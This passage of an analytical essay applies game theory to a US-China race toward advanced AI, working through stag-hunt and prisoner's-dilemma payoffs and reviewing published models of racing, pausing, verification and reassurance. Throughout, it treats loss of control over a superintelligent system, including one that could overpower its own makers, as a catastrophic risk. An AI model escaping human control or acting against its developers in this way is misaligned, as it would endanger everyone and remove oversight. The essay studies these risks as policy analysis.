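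The philosophers say that once doubts about winning are counted, racing is no longer the dominant choice. That is strictly true, since T and R are now equal, but racing still never does worse than restraint and does better if the rival races, so an anxious government would still race. Their argument then depends on the last step, which raises R from 3 to 5 because cooperation limits the dangers and may make war less likely. These are benefits of working agreements, and the question was whether rivals can make such agreements. The philosophers can fairly answer that R is what mutual restraint would be worth if the rivals achieved it. Even so, they arrive at a stag hunt, in which each government holds back only if it expects the other to.

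They try to supply that expectation by pointing out that racing may provoke the rival into racing, since it convinces the rival that it will be dominated unless it races too. They think no government is certain to race whatever happens, so they take no position on what to do about a rival that is. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) likewise concludes that collaboration is the rational American response to China's advances.

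Part of the evidence for this is now out of date, though. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI was under way, citing low government investment in frontier systems, the movement of talent between leading laboratories and countries, and the many powerful models that were free to download. In July 2026, Greminger reports, Trump said that America's goal must be "to dominate the future", and a race is harder to prevent once leaders believe they are in one.

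The other way is to check compliance and punish cheating. With these in place, the philosophers write, cooperation "need not be naïve about adversaries' intent". They admit that few people have made concrete proposals for enforcement, beyond severe economic sanctions. Their case for cooperation therefore depends both on shared interest and on how well inspections and penalties can replace trust in the rival's motives.

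### Who says that trust must come first

Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026. Afterwards, George Chen, a partner at the advisory firm The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". Chen thought more sensitive matters, such as military AI and distillation (training a model on a rival model's output to copy its abilities), could wait for later meetings, but he expected some room for cooperation on issues of common interest in the meantime.

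Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, calls the lack of trust the core constraint on cooperation and says trust is essential for stability. Yet Xiao recommends that the two countries begin without it, taking narrow steps such as exchanges on safety testing and joint exercises that simulate an AI failure, and showing "a willingness to engage even in the absence of trust". Sun Chenghao, at the same Tsinghua centre, told Lim and Kok that an alert system for AI incidents requires no strategic trust beforehand, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable.

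So Chen and Xiao both think some cooperation can happen before trust exists. Some American critics come closer to ruling that out. According to the Center for American Progress, they object that China would not negotiate in good faith and that nobody could monitor or enforce an agreement with it.

### The argument from gaps and good faith

A careful argument for putting trust first would go like this:

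1. Any agreement to limit frontier AI will leave some cases unsettled.
2. Evidence about what the other side has done will often be ambiguous.
3. In unsettled or ambiguous cases, a government will keep cooperating only if it expects good faith from the other.
4. The United States and China do not expect good faith from each other.
5. Therefore they will not make or keep an agreement of substance until they do.

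The proposals do leave gaps. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in favour of pacing, but the letter didn't define the means. Amodei wants companies to take "adequate time" to make their models safe, and two governments could argue for years about what is adequate. Even a simple alert system needs a threshold for reporting, as Paul Triolo told VOA, but the parties can keep the gaps in an alert system small by keeping the agreement narrow. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on incidents that do serious harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Such a shutdown is much easier to identify than a company improving its models too quickly.

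AI also makes it harder to tell what a rival intends, because, as Xiao notes, a malfunction can look like a deliberate attack and leave little time to find out which it was.

Believing that a rival acted in good faith doesn't always require trusting it, because knowing its interests can be enough. Suppose an American AI agent shuts down a Chinese hospital. Beijing might accept that it was an accident because it thinks well of the American government, or because it can't see what Washington would gain from doing it deliberately. A shared interest can partly substitute for trust in this case. It is a much weaker substitute if the ambiguous event is an unexplained surge of activity at an American data centre, because Washington might gain a great deal from secretly training a stronger model. The argument for trust is therefore stronger for limits that each side would like to evade than for accidents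 that nobody wants.

Governments can also cooperate despite doubts about each other when being wrong would do little harm. If China fails to report an incident, the United States is roughly as well off as it would be with no alert system. If China secretly breaks a limit on AI training while the United States obeys it, the United States may lose its lead. A government could reasonably demand much more confidence, whether from trust or from inspections, before agreeing to the training limit.

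Few people would dispute that there is little good faith between the United States and China. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. China called the accusation groundless. In November Bessent promised a dialogue but told his New York audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, The Straits Times reported.

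### Trust that follows cooperation

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that rivals can't cooperate until they trust each other. If they learn to trust each other mainly by cooperating, they can never start. Xiao's answer is that they can start with things that need very little trust. Experts who meet regularly become familiar with each other, the two sides become less uncertain about what the other is doing, and over time they may rebuild "a minimal level of trust—enough to manage risks". Xiao cites the hotlines and arms control agreements of the Cold War as precedents. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also treat trust as a possible result of cooperation.

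Small steps can build only limited trust, though. A government that means to cheat on a large agreement has good reason to keep a small one, because doing so takes little sacrifice and makes it look reliable. Five years of successful expert exchanges would show that both sides value the exchanges, but would be much weaker evidence that either would give up a lead in AI. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could support, according to VOA. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thought that dialogue could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

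A step reveals more about a government's motives if a government planning to cheat would be reluctant to take it. Andrew Kydd modeled gestures of this kind. Brundage and Werner suggest that the United States pay to repair security flaws in widely used free software, which would protect people in China too, and reassure Beijing that it does not mean to destabilise the party's rule. The spending would be more convincing than the reassurance, which any government could offer. The alert system could also reveal motives, depending on how the two governments use it. If Washington reported a serious accident at an American laboratory before anyone in China had noticed it, Beijing would learn more about American intentions than from years of meetings held on schedule.

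## How the danger of racing changes the incentive to cooperate

Whether the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends partly on how dangerous each government thinks racing is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adjusted the payoffs one argument at a time. Calculating the payoffs from the probability of a catastrophe shows how dangerous racing must be to change which game they face, and how confident a government must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same.

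### Payoffs from the chance of a catastrophe

The following model is only an illustration. Its numbers are invented, and it is simpler than the published models discussed later. It uses five quantities:

- W is what a government gains by winning the race.
- D is what it loses if its rival wins and dominates it.
- L is what it loses in a catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of control.
- c1 is the probability of a catastrophe if only one side races.
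- c2 is the probability of a catastrophe if both sides race.

Mutual restraint counts as zero. A government that races alone wins the race but runs the risk c1, which costs it c1 × L on average. A government that holds back alone falls under its rival's domination and runs the same risk, because a catastrophe in one country would harm both. If both race, neither gets ahead and both run the risk c2. The payoffs are therefore:

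- R = 0
- T = W − c1 × L
- P = −c2 × L
- S = −D − c1 × L

If the rival holds back, the government does better to hold back too when c1 × L, the danger of racing alone, is larger than W, the prize. If the rival races, the government does better to hold back only when (c2 − c1) × L is larger than D. Only the extra danger from a second racer counts in this case, because the rival's racing already creates the risk c1 and the government can't remove it by holding back.

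Suppose W = 20, D = 30 and L = 100. Different probabilities of catastrophe then give different games.

| c1 | c2 | T | R | P | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | −20 | −40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | −10 | 0 | −40 | −60 | Stag hunt |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | −10 | 0 | −70 | −60 | Restraint is dominant |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a government that races alone loses 10 on average from the risk of catastrophe but gains 20 by winning. Both governments race, although both know that this creates a one-in-five chance of catastrophe, the outcome they most want to avoid. Their shared fear of it isn't enough to make them cooperate in this game.

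In the stag hunt, the risk lowers a lone racer's payoff by 30, which is more than the prize is worth. So neither government would race if it were sure the other would not. But if China races, the United States does better by racing too (−40) than by accepting domination (−60).

When c2 is 0.7, a second racer adds 40 to the average loss, while the loss from domination is only 30. The United States would therefore hold back even if it were certain that China would race. This is the only case in which a government needs no belief about its rival, so it is the only one in which shared interest is enough by itself.

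A second racer can add at most 0.25 to the probability of catastrophe if its risk is independent of the first racer's and the same size. For example, if each country's AI has an independent 0.3 chance of causing a catastrophe, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.51. The second racer adds 0.21, an expected loss of 21, so the game is still a stag hunt. With these values of D and L, restraint would be dominant only if competition also made each side more careless or made war more likely.

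A greater fear of catastrophe can have the same effect as a higher probability of one. If the probabilities stay at 0.1 and 0.2, racing is dominant when L is below 200, the game is a stag hunt when L is between 200 and 300, and restraint is dominant when L is above 300. A government that considered a catastrophe more than ten times as bad as domination would therefore hold back whatever its rival did, even at these fairly modest probabilities.

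Racing can also be fairly safe with one racer but very dangerous with two. If c1 is 0.1 and c2 is 0.5, each government wants to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races. Game theorists call this chicken. Confidence that the rival will hold back does harm here, because it gives a government a reason to race.

The model's obvious flaw is that a lone racer keeps its prize even if a catastrophe follows. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, assumes that the winner gets the prize only if it keeps control of its AI. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a stag hunt once the probability of catastrophe passes W ÷ (W + L). With the numbers above, that threshold is about 0.17 instead of 0.2. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent.

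The post replies to Hunter Ash, who had argued on social media that deterrence can't stop an AI race unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%", because the losing side can't retaliate. It argues that a 50 percent threshold assumes the harm from a catastrophe is no greater than the benefit of winning. One reader objected that leaders may value winning very highly, since superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work, could let them live much longer. In that case W, the value of winning, might be larger than anyone would guess from a country's interests alone.

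### How confident a government must be

In a stag hunt, a government has to weigh two possible mistakes, holding back when its rival races and racing when its rival would have held back. Let h be the probability that the United States gives to Chinese restraint. American restraint is at least as good as racing when

h × R + (1 − h) × S ≥ h × T + (1 − h) × P.

Collecting the terms gives

h × (R − T) ≥ (1 − h) × (P − S).

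The lowest value of h that satisfies this is the required confidence:

required confidence = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

Here P − S is what a side loses by holding back when its rival races, and R − T is what it loses by racing when its rival holds back. In the stag hunt above, these are 20 and 10, so the required confidence is 20/30, or two-thirds.

The same game can demand much more or much less.

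| Stag hunt with c1 = 0.3 and c2 = 0.4 | P − S | R − T | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 30, L = 100 | 20 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Catastrophe twice as bad (L = 200) | 10 | 40 | 0.20 |
| Domination far worse (D = 130) | 120 | 10 | 0.92 |

Doubling L lowers the payoff from needless racing. It also narrows the gap between racing and holding back when the rival races, because the second racer's extra danger now reduces the payoff by 20 instead of 10. Raising D doesn't affect a government's choice when its rival holds back, so the fear of domination can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But it can make the governments behave as if they were in one, by raising how confident each must be that the other will hold back.

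In the earlier example, a government that mostly distrusted its rival's motives was 0.9 confident of compliance if there were inspections and 0.26 confident without them. If the required confidence is two-thirds, the government can hold back only with inspections. If a catastrophe is twice as bad, 0.26 is enough and it can hold back without them. If the loss from domination is 130, even 0.9 is too low. So two officials who trust China equally little can reach opposite conclusions about an agreement because one is more afraid of an AI catastrophe and the other of Chinese domination.

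A D of 130 means that domination is worse than the catastrophe. This sounds strange if the catastrophe is human extinction, but less so for smaller disasters, or for leaders who care about keeping power more than anything else.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the best-known argument that the AI race is a stag hunt. The title refers to proposals for an American project to build superintelligence, modeled on the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman accept the two assumptions behind these proposals and argue that anyone who holds them should oppose a race.

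The assumptions are that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with their own survival.

Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions imply three dangers, which a state would have to get past one after another:

- **War.** If superintelligence could defeat China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war limited. The United States could avoid this if China didn't understand the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win. But a China that didn't understand the stakes would not be racing, so large a project would be hard to hide, and a China that expected to win would have to be dangerously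 close behind.
- **Loss of control.** Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they think that the sudden improvement most likely to bring a decisive advantage would also be the hardest to control. And a system that could defeat every army would be an extreme threat to its own makers if they lost control of it.
- **Concentration of power.** The few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country too, which would make a coup much easier.

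In the model's terms, they argue that c1 and L are large, because a state that raced alone would face all three dangers. That supports ranking mutual restraint above racing alone, as in a stag hunt. The concentration of power supports this ranking least. It may be terrible for a country, but the people deciding whether to race might expect to hold the power themselves.

Katzke and Futerman also claim that cooperation requires less confidence as the advantage of mutual restraint over mutual racing grows. Because they think this advantage is enormous, they conclude that verification "could be far from perfect" and still allow cooperation.

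The formula shows that making mutual restraint better or mutual racing worse lowers the required confidence if T and S stay the same. But the gap between R and P doesn't determine the required confidence by itself. When D rose from 30 to 130 in the example, the required confidence rose from 0.67 to 0.92, even though R stayed at 0 and P at −40. The required confidence can also rise while the gap widens. If D goes from 30 to 130 and L from 100 to 120, the gap grows from 40 to 48 and the required confidence rises to 0.88.

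A decisive military advantage matters to the paper's argument because it makes an uncontrolled system more dangerous, and also makes it more dangerous to hold back while the rival builds a controlled one. The paper concentrates on the danger of an uncontrolled system when it discusses verification.

Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. A state that puts survival first will go ahead, because 10 percent is less than 20. It would stop only if it were at least 90 percent sure that China would not build superintelligence, which is a demanding standard for any verification system. Katzke and Futerman could answer that the example leaves out war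 and the concentration of power. If all the dangers of racing added up to 50 percent, the state would need to be only 50 percent sure. So the case for imperfect verification depends on racing being very dangerous in absolute terms, and they take no position on how likely loss of control is.

The payoffs they print for a trust dilemma require much less confidence. Each side gets 10 from mutual restraint and 1 from mutual racing, while a side that races alone gets 2 and its victim gets 0. (These figures take the second number in each cell as the row player's, because the usual reading would make restraint dominant, which contradicts their text.) Restraint is then the better choice for a side that sees more than a one-in-nine chance of its rival also holding back. The threshold is so low because being exploited leaves a side only 1 point worse off than a mutual race, which is hard to reconcile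 with the assumption that being at a rival's mercy is as bad as anything that can happen to a state.

That assumption is doubtful. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also treats domination by a rival as equal to catastrophe, but lists this among the most important limitations of its model, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. Without the assumption, holding back alone is less frightening, but so is entering a race that one might lose. The paper predicts that defection would become somewhat more tempting when the risk of catastrophe is low.

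### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Katzke and Futerman model the problem as a stag hunt, in which each side always needs some confidence that the other will cooperate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) goes further and finds conditions under which each state would pause whatever the other did. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Dung is one of its seven authors, and two others hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

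In their model, two states each either race or pause. Four variables determine the result:

- the capability gap, or how far one state is ahead of the other;
- the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, measured against a safe win worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, which makes a lead in capability a less reliable guide to who wins.

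Roussel and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent if the winning state has been racing and at zero if it has paused. They base the 15 percent figure on surveys of AI researchers, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. Racing also makes a state more likely to win. When two states are equally capable and uncertainty is low, a state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82 percent of the time.

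They derive two thresholds for each state, the value C must reach for the state to pause if its rival pauses, and the higher value C must reach for it to pause if its rival races. With their main settings, the formulas give these results for equally capable states.

| Setting | Only a mutual race is stable | A mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable | Only a mutual pause is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
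| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (0.1) | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty (0.2) | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7, low uncertainty | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

Roussel and colleagues call the three ranges Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. Within the Trust range, how much trust a state needs varies widely. For the payoffs in the top row, the formula for required confidence gives 79 percent when C is 2 and 20 percent when C is 5.

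When one state is clearly ahead, a fourth result appears, called Subversion. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and prefers to win safely, but the laggard races because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. With the settings in the top row, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does once C passes about 1.4, but the laggard joins it only when C reaches about 3.6. Above that, a mutual pause is the only stable outcome, although equal rivals would still need trust at the same value of C. This gives some support to Anthropic's view that safety talks go best when one side is far ahead. It also implies that the laggard is the side to worry about, and that it must believe the leader really fears a catastrophe.

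A pause in this model is milder than the word "moratorium" suggests. One of the states still builds superintelligence, and does so without risk, so even a state that pauses alone has some chance of a safe win. That chance is about 18 percent against a racing rival of equal capability, and it is much of the reason a pause can be the best choice whatever the rival does. A treaty under which nobody built superintelligence would offer no such chance. Roussel and colleagues describe the model's uncertainty variable as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always wins, so the variable works more like luck.

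The paper offers signs that the perceived cost of a catastrophe is rising. In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park. Governments have also created AI safety institutes. These are reasonable evidence of growing concern, but C is the cost of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning, and a government that comes to see AI as more powerful may raise its estimate of both. Roussel and colleagues conclude that competition still dominates, though they think the conditions for a pause may be closer than most people assume.

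### RAND's race that ends in sabotage

Root (2026) reaches a much gloomier result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published in June by RAND, an American research organisation. Root also models the United States and China, but starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma about economic growth. Growth is highest if the two cooperate, but sabotage is each country's dominant strategy, so they sabotage each other.

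Root then adds complications one at a time. Breakthroughs that produce destabilising "wonder weapons" make the competition worse, as do repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes. He finds conditions that could support cooperation, in the form of nonproliferation, only when he adds cumulative risks such as misuse, misalignment (AI that pursues the wrong goals) and proliferation.

Root differs from Katzke and Futerman mostly because his first game leaves out the catastrophe, which they include from the beginning. In the illustrative model, setting c1 and c2 to zero gives a lone racer the whole prize of 20 and its rival a loss of 30, so a government has every reason to race. Once Root adds the catastrophe, his conclusion moves toward theirs.

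Katzke and Futerman disagree more sharply with Root about war. They see the danger that a rival will attack as a reason not to race, while Root finds that the option of a preemptive strike strengthens the incentive to compete. Both could be right, because a possible strike endangers the side that might be attacked but could benefit the side that attacks first. Which effect is larger depends on how much a strike could destroy and how likely it is to start a wider war.

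An earlier RAND model is easier to compare with the others because it puts the prize and the danger in one formula. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that AGI will arrive and that one of two countries will build it first. A country can accelerate to improve its chance, but if either does, both suffer a shared harm. Suppose being first is worth 100 more than being second, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance from 50 to 70 percent. The expected gain is then 20. If the shared harm is below 20, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 20, the game is a stag hunt, which they call a coordination game.

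In the stag hunt, the confidence a country needs that its rival will cooperate equals the expected gain divided by the shared cost. With a gain of 20, it is two-thirds if the cost is 30 and one-tenth if the cost is 200. As the cost rises, the required confidence approaches zero but never reaches it, so a country that is certain its rival will accelerate always prefers to accelerate too.

### Why the models disagree

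Abraham and colleagues never find restraint dominant because they assume that two racers are no more dangerous than one (c1 equals c2), so a government gains no safety by holding back while its rival races. They list this assumption as a limitation of their model and say that the strategies would change if a second racer added to the risk. The forum post makes almost the same assumption, since in its main model only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. In the discussion below the post, its author accepts that restraint could be dominant over a wide range if a loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe.

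When the probabilities are equal, P − S equals D, and the size of the catastrophe drops out. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a theory of the AI race on a similar cancellation. In his model, the winner takes almost everything and both countries suffer equally if the technology goes wrong. The harm from a catastrophe therefore cancels out of each country's decision about when to deploy, and a larger catastrophe does not delay deployment. Tan even finds that a larger catastrophe widens what he calls the "suicide region", the conditions under which rational countries deploy although they expect to end up worse off. He also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because the prize for winning will remain.

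This contradicts Abraham and colleagues, who conclude that a larger catastrophe makes cooperation possible. Tan explains that they model the time before a race, when each country can still choose restraint, whereas he assumes that the race is under way and the rival will keep accelerating, which sets h to zero. The harm from a catastrophe cancels out of P − S when c1 equals c2, but it remains in R − T, so it can still deter a government that thinks its rival might hold back. Tan's result therefore argues strongly against relying on fear alone once each side has given up on the other, but only weakly against an agreement that would restore some confidence.

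Whether the rival is bound to keep racing depends partly on what it can see. In Roussel's models, Abraham's basic game and the illustration above, each side chooses only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competitors that can change speed at any moment and watch each other's progress. The competitors are companies interested only in profit, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and the danger depends on how far the most capable system is ahead of it.

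They find the same three ranges as before. When the danger is low, both companies race. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria of the kind they mainly study, in which each company responds only to the current state of the race. When the danger is high, only pacing is an equilibrium. Under pacing, the leader may go somewhat beyond what safety research can handle, but it then stops until safety research or its competitor catches up. A company that is behind keeps going until it draws level.

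Companies can hold back here even if two racers are no more dangerous than one, because a company that pauses can expect its competitor to want to avoid a disaster too. It can expect this without assuming goodwill, as long as the competitor understands the danger. Faster safety research and greater patience both favour pacing. But when the danger grows in proportion to the distance from safety, racing is still a possible equilibrium, even if safety research advances almost as fast as the companies can.

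The result also depends on each company being able to see the other's progress. When Fudenberg and Koh let companies hide new capabilities until they deploy them, pacing becomes harder to sustain. The longer the capabilities stay hidden, the larger the lead a company can build before its competitor can respond.

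## Why rivals who both want restraint may still race

At an event in Washington on 8 September 2026, Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. His reason for not pausing is a prediction about China. In a prisoner's dilemma he wouldn't have needed that prediction, because the United States would do better to race even if China were certain to stop. Taken at face value, then, the remark describes a stag hunt in which Washington sees almost no chance of Chinese restraint. Bessent added that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. That makes holding back alone look terrible, so America would need to be more confident of Chinese restraint before holding back itself.

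He may not have meant it so literally. The Straits Times thought his comments were aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes, and a government that wanted to race anyway could say the same thing. But "we can't pause" still gives Chinese officials a reason to expect racing. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* that a week later China's foreign ministry pushed back against American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering". Anyone in Washington who agreed with Bessent could take that as confirmation.

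### The security dilemma

A country that arms only to defend itself may still frighten its neighbours, who can rarely tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If they arm in response, the first country feels less safe and arms more, and everyone ends up worse off. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. It applies readily to AI, because a model that finds flaws in software can help repair or exploit them, and a data centre built to keep up with a rival looks much like one built to get ahead.

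Robert Jervis based his formal discussion of the dilemma on the stag hunt in 1978. He thought irrationality was part of the reason two governments may race even when both know they would rather hold back together, and that leaders fall into the spiral partly because they don't understand it. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), by the economists Baliga and Sjöström, shows that perfectly rational governments can fall into it too, if each is unsure how willing the other is to race.

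### How fear spreads

Suppose two governments must each choose once between restraint and racing. Each knows its own preferences but not the other's. Both know how common each set of preferences is among possible rivals, and that the other reasons the same way.

| Share of possible rivals | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 10% | They always race |
| 15% | 92% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 60% |
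| 30% | 50% |

The fear spreads in five steps:

1. Since 10% always race, no government can be more than 90% confident that its rival will hold back.
2. That is too little for those that need 92%, so they race as well. Now 25% race, and nobody can be more than 75% confident.
3. That is too little for those that need 80%. Now 45% race, which leaves at most 55% confidence.
4. That is too little for those that need 60%. Now 70% race, which leaves at most 30%.
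5. That is too little for those that need 50%, so everyone races.

Nine in ten of these governments prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, but all of them race. Each is 90% sure that its rival has good motives, but has no confidence that the rival will hold back, because even a rival with good motives will race out of fear.

The governments in the last group are not especially nervous. They would gladly hold back if they had to worry only about the 10% that always race. They race because they expect more nervous governments to race in response to that 10%, and others to race in response to those governments.

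Small changes to the numbers would stop this. If only 7% always raced and the other 3% joined the last group, a government could be 93% confident, which is enough for even the most nervous of the rest. If the third group needed 75% confidence instead of 80%, the fear would stop spreading with only a quarter of governments racing. In both cases a general race would still be an equilibrium, because none of these governments would hold back alone, but it would no longer be the only equilibrium.

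The example also depends on officials reasoning through many steps. Officials who stopped after the third step would expect 55% of rivals to hold back, and those of them who needed only 50% confidence would hold back too. Real governments may not think that many steps ahead, but they could reach the same outcome by reacting as others start to race.

### Baliga and Sjöström's theorem

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, two players decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Each prefers an unarmed opponent, and the worst outcome for each is to be unarmed while the opponent arms. Players vary continuously in how inclined they are to arm, and each knows only its own inclination. A small fraction always arm. The rest prefer that neither side arms, but will arm if they think the opponent will.

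Baliga and Sjöström prove that, under what they call the multiplier condition, the only equilibrium is an arms race with probability one, however small the fraction of players that always arm. The condition concerns how the players' inclinations are distributed. In the worked example's simpler version, a government races out of fear if the share of possible rivals more nervous than itself, including those that always race, is larger than the doubt it can tolerate. A government that needs 80% confidence that its rival will hold back can tolerate 20% doubt, but 25% of its possible rivals are more nervous, so it races. The same is true of every other group.

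A tiny fraction of governments that always race can be enough to make others race. Suppose that fraction is 1%, and the confidence the others need in a rival's restraint is spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Half of the other 99% are more nervous than a government that needs 50% confidence. If they race, they and the 1% make up 50.5% of governments, just over the 50% doubt it can tolerate, so it races too. The same calculation leads every government that needs any confidence at all to race.

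The result depends on several assumptions, including that a country can't infer anything about its rival's inclination to arm from its own, and that there is enough uncertainty about the size of the payoffs, not just their order. In an earlier model by Andrew Kydd, states are either "greedy" or "security seekers". If greedy states are rare enough, security seekers have no reason to arm and the fear never spreads. With AI, a wide range of inclinations seems more realistic. In the illustrative stag hunt, the required confidence varied from 20% to 92% depending on the fear of catastrophe and domination, and an outsider can't easily tell how much a foreign leader fears either.

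Fear doesn't always lead to a race, however. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) presents a different model, in which one side's toughness encourages the other to be tough only if conflict does little harm and moving first is a large advantage. Otherwise it encourages the other side to back down, as in the game of chicken described earlier.

### When talk helps

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it takes no sacrifice and binds nobody. Baliga and Sjöström count arms control treaties as cheap talk, because no world court enforces them. Even a government that plans to race wants its rival to hold back, so every government seems to have reason to claim to be peaceful. If they all made that claim, it would reveal nothing, so it is hard to see how cheap talk could help.

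Yet they find an equilibrium in which talk does reveal something. Their simplest version has three kinds of government:

- A very tough government always arms.
- A normal government arms only if it is almost sure that the other side will.
- A fairly tough government wants above all to match whatever the other side does.

Each government can call itself a dove or a hawk. Saying "dove" is less likely to provoke the rival into arming, but only a government that says "hawk" then knows what to expect from its rival. Normal and very tough governments say "dove", while fairly tough ones say "hawk" because they care most about matching what their rival does.

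Fear stops spreading when the fairly tough governments identify themselves. In the worked example, suppose the three middle groups all said "hawk". A rival that said "dove" would then be one of the 30% or one of the 10%, so a government in the last group could be 75% confident of its restraint and would need only 50%. The example doesn't show that the middle groups would want to say "hawk". Baliga and Sjöström prove that an informative equilibrium exists in their own model, and that if very few players always arm, talk can reduce the probability of an arms race from one to nearly zero.

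Talk makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it, because there is always another equilibrium in which both sides ignore what they hear. Talk doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side is known to prefer arming. It can't solve the problem of false alarms either, since a government with honest intentions may still mistake an accident for an attack.

In this equilibrium, the most dangerous government makes dovish statements, as Hitler's did. In 1935 Germany accepted a naval agreement that limited its fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's. British leaders found Germany's real strength hard to judge but took the risk of signing, and Hitler did not intend to respect the treaties he signed. By the same logic, a hawkish remark like Bessent's does not necessarily mean that a government would race regardless of what its rival did.

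American and Chinese officials are now talking, but not about whether either side will hold back. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said their dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", ChinaTechNews.com reported. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Such talks may prevent a false alarm, but they give each government little new reason to expect the other to pause.

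### Kydd's model of reassurance

When words are not enough, a government can try to prove its motives by what it does. In Kydd's model of how this could work, a government doesn't know whether its rival would return cooperation or exploit it. Cooperation is worth the risk only if the government's trust in its rival exceeds a minimum level.

In the illustrative stag hunt, holding back makes sense only if the rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. If every trustworthy rival holds back and every untrustworthy one races, the rival must therefore be at least two-thirds likely to be trustworthy. If only 80% of trustworthy rivals hold back, because the others are afraid, that minimum rises to 83%.

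A government whose rival rates its trustworthiness below this level can try to win trust by making a sacrifice, but it must be one that an exploitative government would not make. In the payoffs used earlier, a mutual race is worth 2. A trustworthy government that wins its rival's trust gets mutual restraint, worth 4, and an exploitative government that wins it gets to race alone, also worth 4. Each would therefore give up as much as 2 to be believed, so a sacrifice that was equally large for both would not show which kind of government was making it. The sacrifice must take more than 2 from the exploitative government and less than 2 from the trustworthy one. Giving up a weapon that is useful only for attack might do this, because a government with no plans to attack would lose little by it.

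A gesture can build trust even if some exploitative governments would make it too. Suppose the United States sees a 50% chance that China's government is trustworthy, and every trustworthy Chinese government would make a certain gesture. Seeing it would raise the American estimate to at least two-thirds as long as no more than half of exploitative governments would also make it. If the estimate starts at 20%, no more than one in eight could do so, which means that deeper distrust calls for a gesture that is harder to fake.

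### Signals from a country that might come to dominate

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could reassure its rivals before gaining a decisive advantage from AI. They use "restraint" to mean not using such an advantage to threaten another country's survival, which they call "trampling", rather than slowing AI development. But such reassurance could also make slowing down easier, because a China that feared domination less would be willing to slow down with less confidence that the United States would do the same.

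In Patell and Guest's games, an American government is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It chooses a signal, which a rival such as China sees before deciding whether to start a preventive war. If the rival doesn't, the United States gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to use it. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost.

| Type of signal | When the United States pays | Result |
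|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Cannot separate restrained from aggressive |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Cannot separate them |
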